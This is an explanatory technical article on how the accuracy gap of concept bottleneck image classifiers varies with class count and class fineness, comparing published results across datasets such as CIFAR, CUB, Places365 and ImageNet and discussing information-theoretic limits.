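# How the accuracy gap of concept bottleneck models depends on the number of classes and the fineness of the distinctions

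## What is the accuracy gap, and how do the test datasets differ?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores a list of human-readable concepts, such as "red belly" or "cone-shaped beak", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. This lets a person see why the model chose a class and correct a score that looks wrong, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that CBMs are often much less accurate than standard networks, especially on more complex datasets. A dataset can be complex because it has many classes or because its classes look alike, and it is not obvious that either property widens the accuracy gap, let alone both.

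### From photograph to class

Around 2009, researchers classified faces and animals by first predicting named attributes, but end-to-end neural networks soon beat this approach on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and wrote the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a prediction. In most current versions, g consists of a backbone and a concept layer, and f is a final layer.

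A concept bottleneck model might classify a photograph of a scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings, as follows. The backbone, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, converts the photograph into a vector of features, often a thousand or more unnamed numbers. The concept layer converts that vector into one score per concept, such as 0.9 for "red belly", 0.8 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "cone-shaped beak". The final layer, usually linear, multiplies each score by a weight for each class and adds up the results. If the tanager's weights are 2, 2 and −1, its total is 3.2. A cardinal is also red, but has red wings and a thick conical beak, so its weights might be 2, −2 and 1, which gives 0.4. The model answers "scarlet tanager". If the bird were actually a cardinal in deep shade, a user could set the mistaken "black wings" score to zero. The totals would then be 1.6 for the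 tanager and 2.0 for the cardinal, and the model would answer "cardinal".

Koh and colleagues trained the two functions in three ways. An independent CBM learns f from the true concept labels and uses predicted scores only at test time. A sequential CBM learns g first, then fits f to g's outputs, including their errors. A joint CBM learns both at once, with a setting that controls the trade-off between concept accuracy and class accuracy. The choice matters for any comparison of losses because joint training can change the concept scores in whatever way helps class prediction.

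Concepts usually come from human annotation, a language model or unsupervised discovery. In human annotation, people mark which concepts each image shows. For CUB, a collection of bird photographs, Koh and colleagues started with 312 attributes marked by crowdworkers and kept 112 after a majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows were marked as having black wings, all crows got that label. When a language model lists the concepts, no person labels them. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the features that best identify each class, the things commonly seen around it and its broader categories, and filtered the answers. They then took target scores from CLIP, a vision-language model that rates how well an image matches a text. Unsupervised discovery finds recurring patterns in the image features first and names them afterwards. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*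 (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that breaks CLIP features into components and gives each the name of the text closest to it.

### What counts as the model without a bottleneck

The accuracy gap is measured against an unconstrained baseline, a model that does the same job without a concept layer. Koh and colleagues used a baseline they call a standard model, which has the same architecture as the CBM but gets no training signal from concepts. They also tried a version without the narrow layer of 112 units and found no significant change in error, so on CUB the narrowness by itself did not measurably increase error.

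Many later CBMs leave the backbone frozen, and the natural baseline for these is a linear probe, a single linear classifier trained directly on the backbone's features. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It standardises the frozen features, chooses a learning rate on a held-out tenth of the training images, refits the classifier on all the training images and reports accuracy on the official test set. Tapli and colleagues define the accuracy gap against a probe on the same backbone. This is a cleaner comparison than one with a fully fine-tuned network, which differs from a CBM on frozen features in both the bottleneck and the training of the backbone, so the accuracies alone can't show which difference caused the gap.

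The comparison with the probe is even cleaner when the concept layer and the final layer are both linear. If φ is the feature vector, W<sub>c</sub> the concept layer's matrix and W<sub>f</sub> the final layer's, the class scores are W<sub>f</sub>W<sub>c</sub>φ. The two matrices multiply into one, so the CBM is itself a linear classifier on the features, with extra restrictions on how it arrives at its weights, and the probe can represent anything the CBM can.

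Some papers add a baseline with a sparse final layer, in which each class uses only a few features. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues was less accurate than the ordinary baseline but more accurate than the sparse one. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

### Three measures of loss

Let B be the baseline's accuracy and C the CBM's, both in percent.

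- The **accuracy gap** is B − C, in percentage points.
- The **relative loss** is (B − C) / B, the share of the baseline's correct answers that the CBM gives up on balance.
- The **error ratio** is (100 − C) / (100 − B), the CBM's mistakes for every mistake of the baseline.

These three descriptions are nearly equivalent within one dataset, but they can lead to different conclusions when comparing datasets, as two invented results illustrate.

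| | Baseline | CBM | Accuracy gap | Relative loss | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | 95% | 92% | 3 points | 3.2% | 1.60 |
| Hard dataset | 50% | 46% | 4 points | 8.0% | 1.08 |

The bottleneck does more harm on the hard dataset as measured by the gap and the relative loss, but far more harm on the easy one as measured by the error ratio, because the CBM makes 60 percent more mistakes there than the baseline. The gap and the relative loss can also rank datasets differently. A fall from 95 to 91 percent accuracy is a larger gap than a fall from 50 to 47 percent, but a smaller relative loss.

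The two measures can move in opposite directions because relative loss divides the gap by the baseline's accuracy, while the error ratio equals one plus the gap divided by the baseline's error. If the gap stays at three points while the baseline's accuracy falls from 95 to 50 percent, the relative loss rises from 3.2 to 6 percent, but the error ratio falls from 1.60 to 1.06. Baseline accuracy tends to fall as datasets get harder, so a researcher who prefers relative loss will be inclined to find that difficulty makes things worse for CBMs, while one who prefers the error ratio will be inclined to find the opposite from the same results.

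None of the three measures is uniquely correct. The accuracy gap is the easiest to read and doesn't require choosing a denominator, but it should always be reported with the baseline's accuracy. When that accuracy is close to 100 percent, the error ratio is also worth computing. With a baseline at 95 percent, for example, a three-point gap raises the error rate from 5 to 8 percent, which means 60 percent more errors.

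### The datasets

Nine image datasets are most relevant to how the number of classes and the fineness of the distinctions affect the accuracy gap. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey, defines a fine-grained dataset as one whose classes are all types of the same broader thing, such as species of bird. A coarse dataset requires distinguishing between different sorts of thing, and a mixed dataset requires both kinds of distinction.

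| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Fineness | What the classes are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | coarse | animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | mixed | animals, plants, objects, people, outdoor scenes |
| CUB | 200 | about 30 | fine-grained | bird species |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | about 42 | fine-grained | car models |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | about 67 | fine-grained | aircraft variants |
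| Flowers-102 | 102 | 20 | fine-grained | kinds of flower |
| Food-101 | 101 | 750 | fine-grained | kinds of food |
| Places365 | 365 | roughly 2,700 to 5,500 | mixed | scenes |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,280 | mixed | objects and animals |

Most of the per-class figures are the total number of training images divided by the number of classes. The figures for Aircraft and Flowers-102 count training and validation images together, as *LocaLeJEPA* does. The Places365 range is an estimate based on the one to two million training images that Oikarinen and colleagues give for Places365 and ImageNet. Papers also sometimes split the same dataset differently. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, which builds CBMs from the parts of objects, lists 5,726 training images for Flowers-102, nearly three times the usual 2,040.

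The "mixed" datasets combine fine and coarse distinctions in different ways. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky sorts the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five. A model must tell maples from oaks, palms, pines and willows, but also from clocks and skyscrapers. *From Logits to Hierarchies* (2024) notes that ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy. These classes include close relatives, such as the green mamba and the Indian cobra, as well as the school bus. Places365 has separate classes for mountains and snowy mountains.

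Average accuracy on a fine-grained dataset also combines easy distinctions with nearly impossible ones. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, point out that pelicans and sparrows look nothing alike, while even expert bird watchers can barely tell some pairs of sparrow species apart. Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013), in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, merged aircraft models that no one could tell apart by eye, so their "Boeing 737-700" class covers 87 models. Even so, their baseline classifier, a method from before deep learning became standard, recognised 94 percent of Eurofighter Typhoons but only 6 percent of Boeing 737-300s. For Stanford Cars, Krause, Stark and colleagues (2013), in *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization*, compared example images automatically to pick 197 visually distinct types of car, of which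 the version now in use has 196.

### Properties that move together

The table's columns are not independent. The class count rises twentyfold from CIFAR-10 to CUB, but the distinctions also become much finer and the training images per class fall from 5,000 to about 30. If a CBM loses more accuracy on CUB, any of these differences could be responsible. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 doesn't isolate the class count either, because both have 50,000 training images, which leaves CIFAR-100 with only 500 per class.

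Finer classes have fewer images because their members are rarer and fewer people can label them. Maji and colleagues began with about 70,000 photographs by aircraft spotters. Popular Boeing and Airbus variants had thousands of images each, but some rarer models had only a dozen, so they kept the 100 most frequent variants and took 100 images of each. Krause and colleagues had to give crowdworkers a qualifying test on hard examples before trusting them to label car models. Food-101 is the exception, with 750 training and 250 test images for every class, according to *Feature Space Perturbation* (2025).

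Label ambiguity also varies between datasets, and it distorts the measures. Krizhevsky designed CIFAR-10 to avoid it, leaving pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck". *Learning from True-False Labels via Multi-modal Prompt Retrieving* (2024) reports that Food-101's training labels contain some errors but that people have cleaned its test labels. Wrong test labels would affect the comparison more than wrong training labels. Suppose that a tenth of the test labels in the easy dataset above were wrong, and that neither model's predictions matched the wrong labels. The accuracies would drop from 95 and 92 to 85.5 and 82.8. The gap would shrink slightly, from 3 to 2.7 points, but the error ratio would fall from 1.60 to 1.19.

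Errors in the concept labels affect only the CBM, while errors in the class labels affect both models, and CUB's concept labels are unreliable. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-wide concept labels that CBMs usually train on agree with the original labels for each photograph on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes by the single crowdworker who labelled each image, and some arises because a bird's legs are out of the picture or because males and females of a species differ. Saralajew and colleagues advise against reading much into differences in CUB accuracy, and that advice applies to the gap as well.

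Experimental setups also differ between datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues used a CLIP backbone for the two CIFAR datasets, a network trained on CUB for CUB, and one trained on ImageNet for ImageNet and Places365. They generally used more concepts for datasets with more classes, from 128 for CIFAR-10 to 4,505 for ImageNet, but they used only 211 for CUB, about one per species, compared with nearly 13 per class for CIFAR-10. Caltech, which distributes CUB, warns that its photographs overlap with ImageNet, so a backbone trained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of CUB's test images.

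Test sets differ in size, and small gaps are harder to distinguish from noise on smaller ones. At 90 percent accuracy, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about half a point on the 3,333 test images of FGVC-Aircraft and 0.13 points on ImageNet's 50,000. The noise in the gap also depends on how often the two models fail on the same images.

A few datasets in the table nearly match. Aircraft, Flowers-102 and Food-101 are all fine-grained with about a hundred classes, but they range from 20 to 750 training images per class, so comparing them gives some indication of how having few training images affects the gap. CIFAR-100 and Food-101 have almost the same number of classes and a similar number of images per class, but differ in fineness. They also differ in resolution, since CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels square and Food-101 images are up to 512 pixels on a side.

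## Do published gaps rise from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet?

Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) was the first concept bottleneck model to scale to ImageNet, so its results were also the first to cover datasets from 10 to 1,000 classes. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still takes its baseline figures from the 2023 table. The accuracy gap in that table does not grow with the number of classes, as it should if extra classes reduced a CBM's accuracy.

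| Dataset | Classes | Baseline | CBM | Accuracy gap | Relative loss | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.80% | 86.40% | 2.40 | 2.7% | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.10% | 65.13% | 4.97 | 7.1% | 1.17 |
| CUB | 200 | 76.70% | 74.31% | 2.39 | 3.1% | 1.10 |
| Places365 | 365 | 48.56% | 43.68% | 4.88 | 10.0% | 1.09 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.13% | 71.95% | 4.18 | 5.5% | 1.18 |

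The gap doubles from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, returns to its CIFAR-10 level on CUB, and is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, even though ImageNet has ten times as many classes. The worst-affected dataset depends on which of the other two measures is used. Places365 has the largest relative loss but the smallest error ratio, because its baseline already misclassifies more than half the images.

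Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the datasets by class count matches their order by accuracy gap. It is 1 if the gap rises with every step up in class count and −1 if it falls with every step. For five datasets the formula is 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a dataset's two ranks. In order of increasing class count, the datasets' gaps rank 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, where 1 is the smallest gap. The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for relative loss and −0.4 for the error ratio, so the direction of the trend depends on the measure.

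### How little five datasets can show

None of these correlations is strong evidence that the loss depends on class count. Five datasets can be ordered in 120 ways, and if class count had no bearing on the loss, each order would be equally likely. The correlation is 0.5 or higher in 27 of these orders and −0.5 or lower in another 27, so a correlation at least as strong as the one for relative loss would occur by chance 45 percent of the time. Only a perfect correlation, 1 or −1, would be significant in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

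The ranking of the gaps could also easily change. The gaps for CIFAR-10 and CUB differ by 0.01 points, while the CUB model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.29 points over three training runs. The gaps for CIFAR-100 and Places365 differ by only 0.09 points. If the order within both pairs were reversed, the correlation between class count and gap would be 0.5 instead of 0.1.

It is safer to read the table as two clusters, with gaps near 2.4 points for CIFAR-10 and CUB and between 4 and 5 points for the other three datasets. Neither class count nor fineness explains this grouping, because the coarsest dataset, CIFAR-10, falls in the same cluster as the most fine-grained, CUB.

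### The backbone's training

Unlike the ordinary baseline, the CBMs in the table have sparse final layers, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so the gap combines the accuracy lost by going through concepts with the accuracy lost by using only a few of them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse baseline, which uses about the same number of raw backbone features for each class.

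| Dataset | Backbone's training data | Sparse baseline | CBM | CBM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP's images and captions | 82.96% | 86.40% | +3.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP's images and captions | 58.34% | 65.13% | +6.79 |
| CUB | CUB | 75.96% | 74.31% | −1.65 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 38.46% | 43.68% | +5.22 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 74.35% | 71.95% | −2.40 |

They concluded from this comparison that the concept layer itself does not reduce accuracy. That is fair as an average over the five datasets, but the CBM is more accurate on three and less accurate on the other two, which are the only ones on which the backbone had been trained. The number of classes doesn't predict the sign of the gap, since the CBM is more accurate with 10, 100 and 365 classes and less accurate with 200 and 1,000.

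A plausible explanation is that the concept layer helps only when sparsity has removed accuracy that it can recover. A network trained to tell 200 bird species apart learns final features that let a linear layer separate those species, so a few features per species preserve most of the accuracy. Sparsity lowers the baseline's accuracy by only 0.7 points on CUB and 1.8 on ImageNet. A backbone trained for a different task spreads the relevant information over many features, and discarding most of them lowers accuracy by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 10.1 on Places365 and 11.8 on CIFAR-100. The concept layer recovers some of this loss because each concept score is a weighted sum of all the backbone's features, so thirty concepts can draw on far more of the backbone than thirty raw features can. When sparsity removes almost no accuracy, the concept layer has little to recover, but the errors that the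 concepts introduce still lower accuracy.

If this is right, changing the backbone should change the sign of the gap. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reran Label-free CBM and both baselines on all five datasets, once with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the shared backbone and once with its larger ViT-L/14. Each sparse model had roughly 30 weights per class. The CBM beat the sparse baseline on every dataset with both backbones. On ImageNet, where it had trailed by 2.4 points, it led by 9.0 with ResNet-50 and 6.7 with ViT-L/14.

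The ordinary gaps moved as well, and they moved most where the original backbone had enjoyed its advantage.

| Label-free CBM's accuracy gap | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbones | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 throughout | 2.4 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 throughout | 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The original experiment also used CLIP's ResNet-50 for the two CIFAR datasets, so they serve as a check on the second row, and their gaps hardly change. The gap for Places365 also changes little. CUB's gap goes from the smallest in the table to by far the largest. Du and colleagues mention that some earlier work used a CUB-trained network to get higher accuracy on CUB, and that network evidently also made the gap look small. When every dataset uses the same backbone, the correlation between gap and class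 count is 0.5 for ResNet-50 and 0.3 for ViT-L/14, but neither is distinguishable from chance.

A CBM can beat a sparse baseline even when the backbone was trained on the dataset itself. Xie and colleagues kept the original backbones and the original concepts for each dataset's own classes, and added a second level of broader categories. For ImageNet, they had GPT-4 sort the thousand classes into 61 categories. They gave each level its own concept layer and final layer, and trained the two levels to agree. Their model reaches 75.54 percent on ImageNet, above the sparse baseline, but still falls slightly below it on CUB. Its gaps to the ordinary baseline are 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, 1.4 on CUB, 1.0 on Places365 and 0.6 on ImageNet. CUB, which tied for the smallest gap under Label-free CBM, now has the largest, and ImageNet's gap is a seventh of what it was. Part of the improvement may come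 from the extra information in the broader categories, which neither baseline received, but it is hard to regard a gap that can change this much on the same backbone as a property of the dataset.

The sparsity limit alone can also change the order of the gaps. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed it from their CBM, the gaps, from the dataset with the fewest classes to the one with the most, became 1.3, 2.2, 2.5, 0.3 and 2.0 points. Places365 went from the second-largest gap to the smallest. CUB was the only dataset where accuracy did not improve, because the model began to overfit without the limit.

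### What "more complex" could mean

Oikarinen and colleagues remark that CBMs fall further behind standard networks on more complex datasets. They were describing the CBMs that came before their own, so the fairest test uses the earlier method in their table, Post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network. Its gap rises from 18.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 26.9 on CIFAR-100, which supports the remark. But the gap is 17.1 points on CUB, which counts against the remark if 200 kinds of bird are more complex than ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The table has no Post-hoc results for Places365 or ImageNet, so it provides no evidence for the claim about earlier CBMs on the largest datasets.

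For Label-free CBM itself, how well the remark fits the results depends on how complexity is measured. The rank correlation between the gap and the number of classes is only 0.1, as calculated above. The fit is much better if a complex dataset is one where the unconstrained baseline has low accuracy, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. From the highest baseline accuracy to the lowest, the gaps are 2.40 on CIFAR-10, 2.39 on CUB, 4.18 on ImageNet, 4.97 on CIFAR-100 and 4.88 on Places365.

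The gap rises only loosely with the baseline's error rate in the results of Du and colleagues, where the correlation is 0.1 with ResNet-50 and 0.5 with ViT-L/14. A stronger relationship would make sense, because a slightly wrong concept score can change the answer on an image that the baseline classifies by a narrow margin, and a hard dataset should contain more such images. The correlations are low mostly because of CUB. Moving from the bird-trained network to CLIP's ResNet-50 raised the baseline's error rate on CUB only from 23 to 29 percent but made the gap almost six times as large, so the error rate evidently didn't reflect what had gone wrong for the CBM.

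### Other CBMs, each against its own probe

Label-free CBM could have weaknesses that other methods don't share. Two later methods, which take their concepts from images instead of from a language model, provide a comparison. Both have linear-probe baselines on the same backbone.

DCBM (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) uses a segmentation model to cut training images into regions. CLIP turns each region into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups, usually 2,048. The centre of each group becomes a concept, which might be a bird's legs or a stretch of mountain range. An image's score for a concept measures how far the image's CLIP vector points towards that centre. A linear final layer, trained with a penalty on large weights, predicts the class from these scores.

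DN-CBM, from *Discover-then-Name* by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), uses a sparse autoencoder. This small network turns a feature vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. Each position in the list tends to respond to one kind of thing, and the method names the position after the English word with the closest CLIP vector. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder once, on a general collection of captioned images, and reused it for every dataset.

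Both groups tested three CLIP backbones. The table below shows the gaps on the largest, ViT-L/14. For comparison, the last two rows show Label-free CBM results from two different groups.

| Accuracy gap on CLIP ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, Prasse and colleagues | 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| DN-CBM, Rao and colleagues | −0.1 | 1.5 | – | 0.0 | 0.3 |
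| Label-free CBM, Prasse and colleagues | 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 | – |
| Label-free CBM, Du and colleagues | 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

DCBM is the best evidence in this group that the gap grows with class count. Class count has a correlation of 0.9 with the gap and 1 with relative loss, but only 0.4 with the error ratio. Prasse and colleagues tried three ways of cutting out the regions, and in each case CIFAR-10 had the smallest gap and ImageNet the largest. The three results share the same probes and nearly the same procedure, so they are not independent confirmations.

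Part of the trend may come from the procedure. Every dataset gets 2,048 concepts, which is about 200 per class for CIFAR-10 and two per class for ImageNet, and Prasse and colleagues found that doubling the number of concepts improved accuracy on ImageNet. They also chose the learning rate and the penalty by experimenting on CUB and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, then used those settings throughout. A model tuned on small problems could easily fall short on a large one for reasons that have little to do with concepts. Separating these explanations would require tuning the number of concepts and the penalty for each dataset, then checking whether the gap still grows.

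DN-CBM comes closer to that test, and the slope is gone. Its largest gap is on CIFAR-100, and it loses almost nothing on Places365 or ImageNet. The pattern is much the same on smaller backbones:

| DN-CBM's accuracy gap | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 2.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

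A CBM can therefore handle a thousand classes without losing several points of accuracy. But DN-CBM has a very wide bottleneck, which on ResNet-50 turns 1,024 features into 8,192 concepts. Rao and colleagues also chose the strength of the sparsity penalty by accuracy on held-out images, with zero among the options. The negative gaps are plausible because the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, so the CBM is not a linear function of the features and can in principle fit patterns that a linear probe cannot.

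DN-CBM has no result for CUB, and Rao and colleagues say that their autoencoder did not pick up very fine-grained concepts such as parts of a bird's body. A reproduction study, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025), supported the core ideas less strongly than the original paper did and found that many active concepts did not match their names.

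In these results, the accuracy gap depends more on the method than on the dataset. Rao and colleagues also ran Label-free CBM on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and compared it with the same probes. Label-free CBM lost between 4.4 and 5.8 points on CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet, while DN-CBM lost at most 2.8. On Places365 with ResNet-50, the two methods' losses differed by 4.5 points, which is more than either method's losses differed between any two datasets.

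The same method on the same backbone can have quite different gaps in different papers. The last two rows of the ViT-L/14 table are for one method, and their CUB baselines agree to within half a point, but the CUB gaps are 5.6 and 9.8 points. Du and colleagues' tighter limit on concepts per class may explain some of this difference. The results also vary for CDM, a method that learns to select the relevant concepts for each image. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-L/14, Rao and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.4 percent for CDM, and Prasse and colleagues report 82.2 percent. The probe's accuracy is 87.5 percent, so the gap is either 1.1 or 5.3 points. A difference of two or three points between datasets is therefore weak evidence when the figures come from different papers.

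The only consistent ordering is that CIFAR-100 has a larger gap than CIFAR-10, usually by one to four points, for Label-free CBM, DCBM and DN-CBM on every backbone. These two datasets are more alike than any other pair in the tables, so this comparison has the fewest possible explanations besides class count. The order of the datasets with more than a hundred classes varies with the method and the backbone.

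## Why might more classes or finer distinctions cost accuracy?

A CBM could lose accuracy on harder datasets because its concept scores carry too little information to distinguish many classes. Different classes could also have scores that are close together, or similar classes could differ in so few concepts that one misjudged concept causes an error. These arguments don't by themselves show that the accuracy gap would widen, because the classifier that the CBM is compared with also does worse on hard tasks.

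### The information a class label needs

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ classes. Choosing among C equally likely classes takes log₂ C bits, which is 3.3 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, 7.6 for the 200 of CUB and 10.0 for the 1,000 of ImageNet. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 therefore only triples the information needed.

Fano's inequality converts a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it with two questions. Someone who has seen the model's answer and wants to know the true class can first ask whether the answer is right. If the model's error rate is P, this question settles at most H₂(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) bits of uncertainty. When the answer is wrong, C − 1 classes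 remain, so finding the right one takes at most another log₂(C − 1) bits. If the model's answer carries I bits about the class, then

log₂ C − I ≤ H₂(P) + P log₂(C − 1).

Since H₂(P) is never more than 1, this gives a simpler but slightly weaker bound:

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ C.

The final layer of a CBM receives only the concept scores, so its answer cannot carry more information about the class than they do. Suppose the scores can carry at most 8 bits. With 1,000 equally likely classes, the simple form of Fano's inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 9/9.97, or about 10 percent, and the full inequality raises this minimum to about 14 percent. With 10 classes, or even 200, 8 bits are enough to identify the class, so this limit does not make errors unavoidable.

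Real models can do much worse than this minimum. Eight yes-or-no concepts have only 256 combinations, so a model that uses them can name at most 256 of the 1,000 classes and will be wrong at least 74 percent of the time. To reach an error rate of 14 percent, a model would need graded scores, and its errors would have to be spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

Still, the number of concepts needed rises slowly with the number of classes. Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions*, studied classifiers that combine yes-or-no tests, each checking which side of a random plane a feature vector lies on. When the vectors have enough dimensions, 2 log₂ C + log₂(1/δ) tests give each of C classes a different pattern of answers with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 99 percent chance, that is 14 tests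 for 10 classes, 22 for 200 and 27 for 1,000. With noisy observations and perpendicular planes, a number of tests proportional to log((C − 1)/δ) is enough, where δ is now the acceptable error rate. At an error rate of 1 percent, that number is 1.7 times as large for 1,000 classes as for 10.

Label-free CBM's concept lists are far longer than these minimums, but a long list can carry little information if the concepts are noisy or describe the wrong things. The 112 attributes commonly used for CUB have far more possible combinations than there are bird species. Yet when Saralajew and colleagues trained a classifier on the attributes that crowdworkers had recorded for each photograph, it identified only 37.5 percent of test birds correctly.

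The information argument assumes that a concept score carries only what its name means. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) states the usual view that the chosen concepts limit a CBM's accuracy because they form an information bottleneck. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue instead that training pushes each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that even a random concept layer preserves everything a linear classifier needs if it has at least as many concepts as the backbone has features. A shortage of information is therefore a plausible cause of an accuracy gap mainly when there are few concepts,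 when the scores are coarse, or when each class may use only a few concepts.

### Crowding in the space of concept scores

Without noise, two graded scores are enough to separate any number of classes. Suppose the scores are coordinates, the C classes are points spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, and the final layer's two weights for each class are the coordinates of its point. An image whose scores fall exactly on its class's point gets a total of 1 for that class and cos(2π/C) for each of the two neighbouring classes. The remaining classes get less, so the model is always right, by a margin of 1 − cos(2π/C).

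That margin falls from 0.19 with 10 classes to about 0.00002 with 1,000. Tolerance for shifts in the scores falls less steeply, because neighbouring classes also have more similar weights, so a given shift changes the difference between their totals less. The smallest shift that can change the answer is sin(π/C), which shrinks about a hundredfold while the margin shrinks almost ten-thousandfold. The last column below gives approximate accuracy when each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

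| Classes on the circle | Margin | Smallest shift that can cause an error | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.31 | almost 100% |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.003 | 5% |

So class count imposes no hard limit here. It reduces the amount of noise that the model can tolerate.

Equal spacing separates classes best in two dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, for a measure of separation that equals the margin on the circle. In *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with only two features on all ten handwritten digits, and it learned to place them at nearly equal intervals.

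The crowding disappears quickly with more dimensions. Jiang and colleagues showed that the best possible separation is at least 1 when the number of classes is no more than twice the number of dimensions. A thousand classes in 500 dimensions can therefore be five times as well separated as ten classes on a circle. The number of dimensions needed for a given separation grows only with the logarithm of the class count. When they reduced the number of features in an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy fell slowly, roughly in step with the best possible separation. By this standard, DCBM's 2,048 concepts would be ample for ImageNet, so a lack of dimensions alone can't explain why its gap was largest there.

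These results assume that training can place the classes anywhere, but named concepts restrict their placement. The green mamba and the Indian cobra will both score high on "scales" and "long thin body", so a concept layer that scores these concepts accurately has to place the two snakes close together, however many dimensions it has.

Unconstrained networks also tend to put similar classes next to each other, and this improves their accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two features on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement of the four classes is a square, and in all five training runs cats and dogs ended up at neighbouring corners. When the researchers fixed cats and dogs at opposite corners, accuracy was 90.0 percent, compared with 91.9 and 92.1 percent for the two arrangements that made them neighbours. A few similar classes can therefore be severely crowded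 even when there is plenty of room elsewhere.

### Attributes that separate near neighbours

Suppose two bird species differ in m yes-or-no attributes, and the model misjudges each attribute independently with probability 0.1. If it chooses between the species by majority vote over those attributes, it picks the wrong species whenever it misjudges more than half of them. For m = 3, the probability of picking the wrong species is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

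| Attributes that differ | Confusion at 10% misjudgement | Confusion at 18% misjudgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.4% |

The last column uses the rate at which CUB's species-wide attribute labels disagree with the labels for individual photographs. On this account, a subtle distinction is one with a small m, and it lowers accuracy more when judgements are noisier.

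Adding classes matters much less if they differ in many attributes. If a bird has 999 rivals that each differ from it in 15 attributes, and the misjudgement rate is still 10 percent, the chance of confusing it with a given rival is about 0.0034 percent, so the chance of confusing it with at least one of them is at most 3.4 percent. The chance is higher, at 10 percent, with a single rival that differs in only one attribute.

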